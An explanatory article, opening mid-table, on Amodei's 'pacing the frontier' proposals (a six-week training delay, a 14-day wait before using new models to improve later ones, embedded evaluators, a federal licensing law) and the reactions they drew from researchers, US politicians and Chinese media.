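|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic promised them in September without conditions and had begun working with some by November. | Ask the evaluators what they could see. |
| Later training of the next model | At least six weeks' delay, from November to January, and longer if security and alignment are not good enough by then | Only people with access to internal plans would know when training would otherwise have begun. |
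| A wait before using a new model to improve later ones | 14 days, as an experiment, for each model that "advances the frontier" | Evaluators could compare dates, once somebody settles which models count. |
| Moving staff to safety and security | Dozens have moved indefinitely, and more than 100 others are to follow. | Compare the sizes of the teams before and after. |
| Stopping altogether | If Anthropic came to believe that it is not possible to build AI safely | Nobody outside can observe what the company's leaders believe. |

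Amodei called these "first steps" that Anthropic hoped "to formalize over time". Until Anthropic formalizes the 14-day wait, it is an announced experiment that the company could end without breaking a rule. The training delay was already under way when Amodei announced it, so he was mainly reporting something Anthropic had already started.

The promise to stop appears in brackets, in a sentence that calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He presumably meant that nobody could stop the whole field, though Anthropic could stop its own work. The pause commitment that Anthropic removed in February depended on test results and security measures. The promise in brackets depends on a belief held by the company's leaders, so it is almost impossible to enforce, though an employee could still hold the company to it by reporting that they had changed their minds.

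He also asked for a federal law, and *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes parts of his proposal. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and the government could block releases and internal training.

The law would also limit recursive self-improvement. Amodei pointed out that companies have used AI for years to write code for filtering data, which worries nobody, while a model that built its successor without human involvement would be dangerous. He proposed separating the two with a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A company that finished such a model on 1 March could not use it for this work until 30 April at the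 earliest, compared with 15 March under Anthropic's own 14-day trial.

### How much time six weeks buys

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that is three months ahead of its nearest rival gives up half its lead by waiting six weeks.

Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, asked how much later dangerous capabilities would arrive because Anthropic delayed the training run. The group's model gave a median of only two or three days, which he thought slightly too low. The effect is so small because Anthropic continued its research during the delay, so the next model can start from better methods. He expected a larger effect from the 14-day wait if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research. Full automation of that research would then come about two weeks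 later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. The proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. All these figures are highly uncertain.

Amodei was measuring what the delay cost Anthropic, and Lifland was measuring how much time it gained for everyone else. Both could be right, because a delay can be expensive for a company and still give the world very little extra time.

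It is also unclear whether Anthropic's slowdown was expensive. The company's shares rose by roughly 7 per cent after the announcement, according to Nolan. The Associated Press had reported that AI stocks plunged in September after the calls to slow the industry down, so investors seem to have feared a general slowdown more than this one. The rise is weak evidence, however, because investors may have been reacting to rumours that spread that weekend that Anthropic had found a way to use AI against encryption.

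Readers of the LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wondered whether anyone could tell the delay from "safety-washing". One suggested that Anthropic might have just finished a large training run and would have spent the six weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another expected an insider to expose such a trick. A third thought safety problems had slowed OpenAI by about as much that autumn, in which case Anthropic lost less than six weeks relative to OpenAI. The embedded evaluators could settle whether the pause changed Anthropic's training schedule if the company let them see its plans and publish what they found.

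The headlines made the scope of the delay unclear. Fortune reported in its headline that Anthropic was pausing the "release" of its next model, but Anthropic had delayed training. The LessWrong headline used "paused", which is a fair word for one training run, but someone who read only that headline would be surprised to learn that the essay rejects pausing AI development.

### Readers who wanted more, and readers who wanted less

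Lifland welcomed Amodei's essay but wanted a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible. Lifland argued that a pause would buy time and show China that the United States was serious, and that the two governments could then negotiate a long slowdown. If negotiations failed because China was determined to race, Lifland thought American companies should resume as slowly as they could without losing.

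The disagreement is largely about how long it will take to make superintelligent AI safe. Amodei thought an extra year or two would help greatly. Lifland thought the work would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, so a slowdown within the United States could not be enough. Amodei's figures lend some support to Lifland's view. He put the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than 6 to 12 months, which is less than the year or two he wanted to gain. His plan therefore works only if China agrees to slow down or falls further behind.

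One of the LessWrong commenters explained why Amodei might nonetheless refuse to stop alone. An executive might think AI has an 80 per cent chance of turning out well if her company builds it quickly, but only a 60 per cent chance if a rival does. By her estimates, stopping would make things worse, even though she finds a 20 per cent risk of disaster appalling. The reasoning is sound if her estimates are, but if the heads of several companies all believe this about one another, none of them will stop.

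In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with Amodei that federal law should leave states free to go further and should not weaken companies' liability for harm. He was much less impressed by the idea of a "race to the top", in which Anthropic stays at the front so that others copy its safety practices. In his view, this draws competitors into a race towards superintelligence as well as one towards better practices. He thought this was a bad trade because the best practices on offer were still "woefully inadequate".

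In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objected to the person proposing the slowdown. Amodei's company was winning the race, preparing to sell shares and boasting of a $30 trillion market, so Karpf asked whether the industry should regulate itself at all. The November essay partly answers his objection, since a government that could block training would not leave the decision to Anthropic. But Anthropic had itself chosen and defined the steps it had taken by then.

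The Future of Life Institute responded after a week of speeches at the United Nations, where the secretary-general had called for "responsible pacing" and Altman and Amodei had briefed the Security Council. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, called such appeals "welcome" but wanted every country to license AI systems, make executives criminally liable for significant harm, and halt recursive self-improvement. He did not say which uses of AI the halt would cover. If recursive self-improvement includes the whole range that Amodei described, a halt would forbid using AI to write code for filtering training data.

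Some people thought even Amodei's version went too far. President Trump responded to the September essay by saying that "whoever wins AI, wins", and told the United Nations that he rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said that a moratorium would make the country lose its edge over China and that companies could regulate themselves. Amodei had not asked for a moratorium. The title of Kumar's (2026) article in TIME, *The Case Against Pacing the AI Frontier*, makes sense only if readers take pacing to mean slowing down. Amodei had defined it as taking adequate time to make a model safe, which few people would argue against.

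### The "Cold War script"

The best-known Chinese response began with a commentary that Global Times, a state-run newspaper, published the day after the first essay. Beijing Daily's *瞄准中国AI！美国“科技右翼”端出冷战剧本* (2026) reprints it under a headline that accuses America's "tech right" of serving up a Cold War script. The Chinese version of Amodei's title means roughly "we must control the rhythm of frontier development", so in Chinese he appeared to be asking for control, which sounds more threatening coming from a foreign competitor.

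The commentators accepted that people everywhere face a real danger of losing control of AI, but they objected to the order of Amodei's plan. As they described it, the United States would first widen its lead by denying China advanced chips, stopping Chinese companies from training on American models' outputs, and guarding model weights, and only then negotiate a joint slowdown. They concluded that controlling the pace is meaningless without a country as important to AI as China. Lifland reached a similar conclusion about China's importance from the opposite political direction.

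Much of Beijing's reading of Amodei's plan as a Cold War script is fair. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) quotes his request that Washington "not sell powerful AI chips" to China, and Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice America's lead. The chip restrictions also matter to his plan because, without an agreement, they are his main way of gaining time. But the label doesn't fit Anthropic's promise to admit evaluators whatever China did.

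Other Chinese readers suspected business motives. Global Times made the charge in a 2026 headline, *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests*, and Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with China's open models. Qi (2026) reported in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* that some Chinese experts thought Amodei and his American opponents shared the aim of containing China. The experts were right that both sides wanted to keep the American lead, but they overlooked a real dispute about how fast the United States should go.

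The Chinese government was more restrained than the newspaper. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) quotes Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, criticising fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" and calling for open development of AI "for good and for all". The quoted remarks do not mention the Cold War. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) separates his words from the newspaper's, and The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026) names the newspaper in its headline. But Stan's headline attributes the phrase to "Beijing", and TechRadar presented the spokesperson's and the newspaper's comments as a single official verdict.

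The difference mattered because Trump and Xi Jinping were due to discuss AI ten days later. A reader of the merged version would have thought China had rejected cooperation, when its spokesperson had left room for it. By Amodei's account, the White House afterwards took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. That is modest cooperation, and it leaves open the question the analyst Lizzi Lee put to Castillo and Chan about what cooperation on safety would look like while the United States was also restricting China's access to computing power.

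### Agreement on the word

The word "pacing" made it easy for rivals to agree in public. Altman endorsed it within hours, and he might well have been slower to match a promise that came with a demand to stop training. The secretary-general of the United Nations could use the word without choosing between a waiting period and a treaty. This helped the evaluators, because almost any version of pacing needs somebody to verify it.

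The breadth was less useful for deciding how fast to go. Lifland wanted a pause, which Amodei's definition excludes. Amodei favoured blocking models that passed certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match, while Lifland preferred a cap on the computing power companies use for AI research. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* describes Altman taking his staff through three proposals the industry had discussed, and predicts that OpenAI will struggle to get every developer to agree.

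By early December, Anthropic's only continuing limit on its own speed was the 14-day trial. The legislators had asked the companies to negotiate a shared framework immediately, but Amodei maintained that some useful forms of coordination were legally difficult without government support. According to Constantin, Amodei wanted a waiver from American antitrust law.
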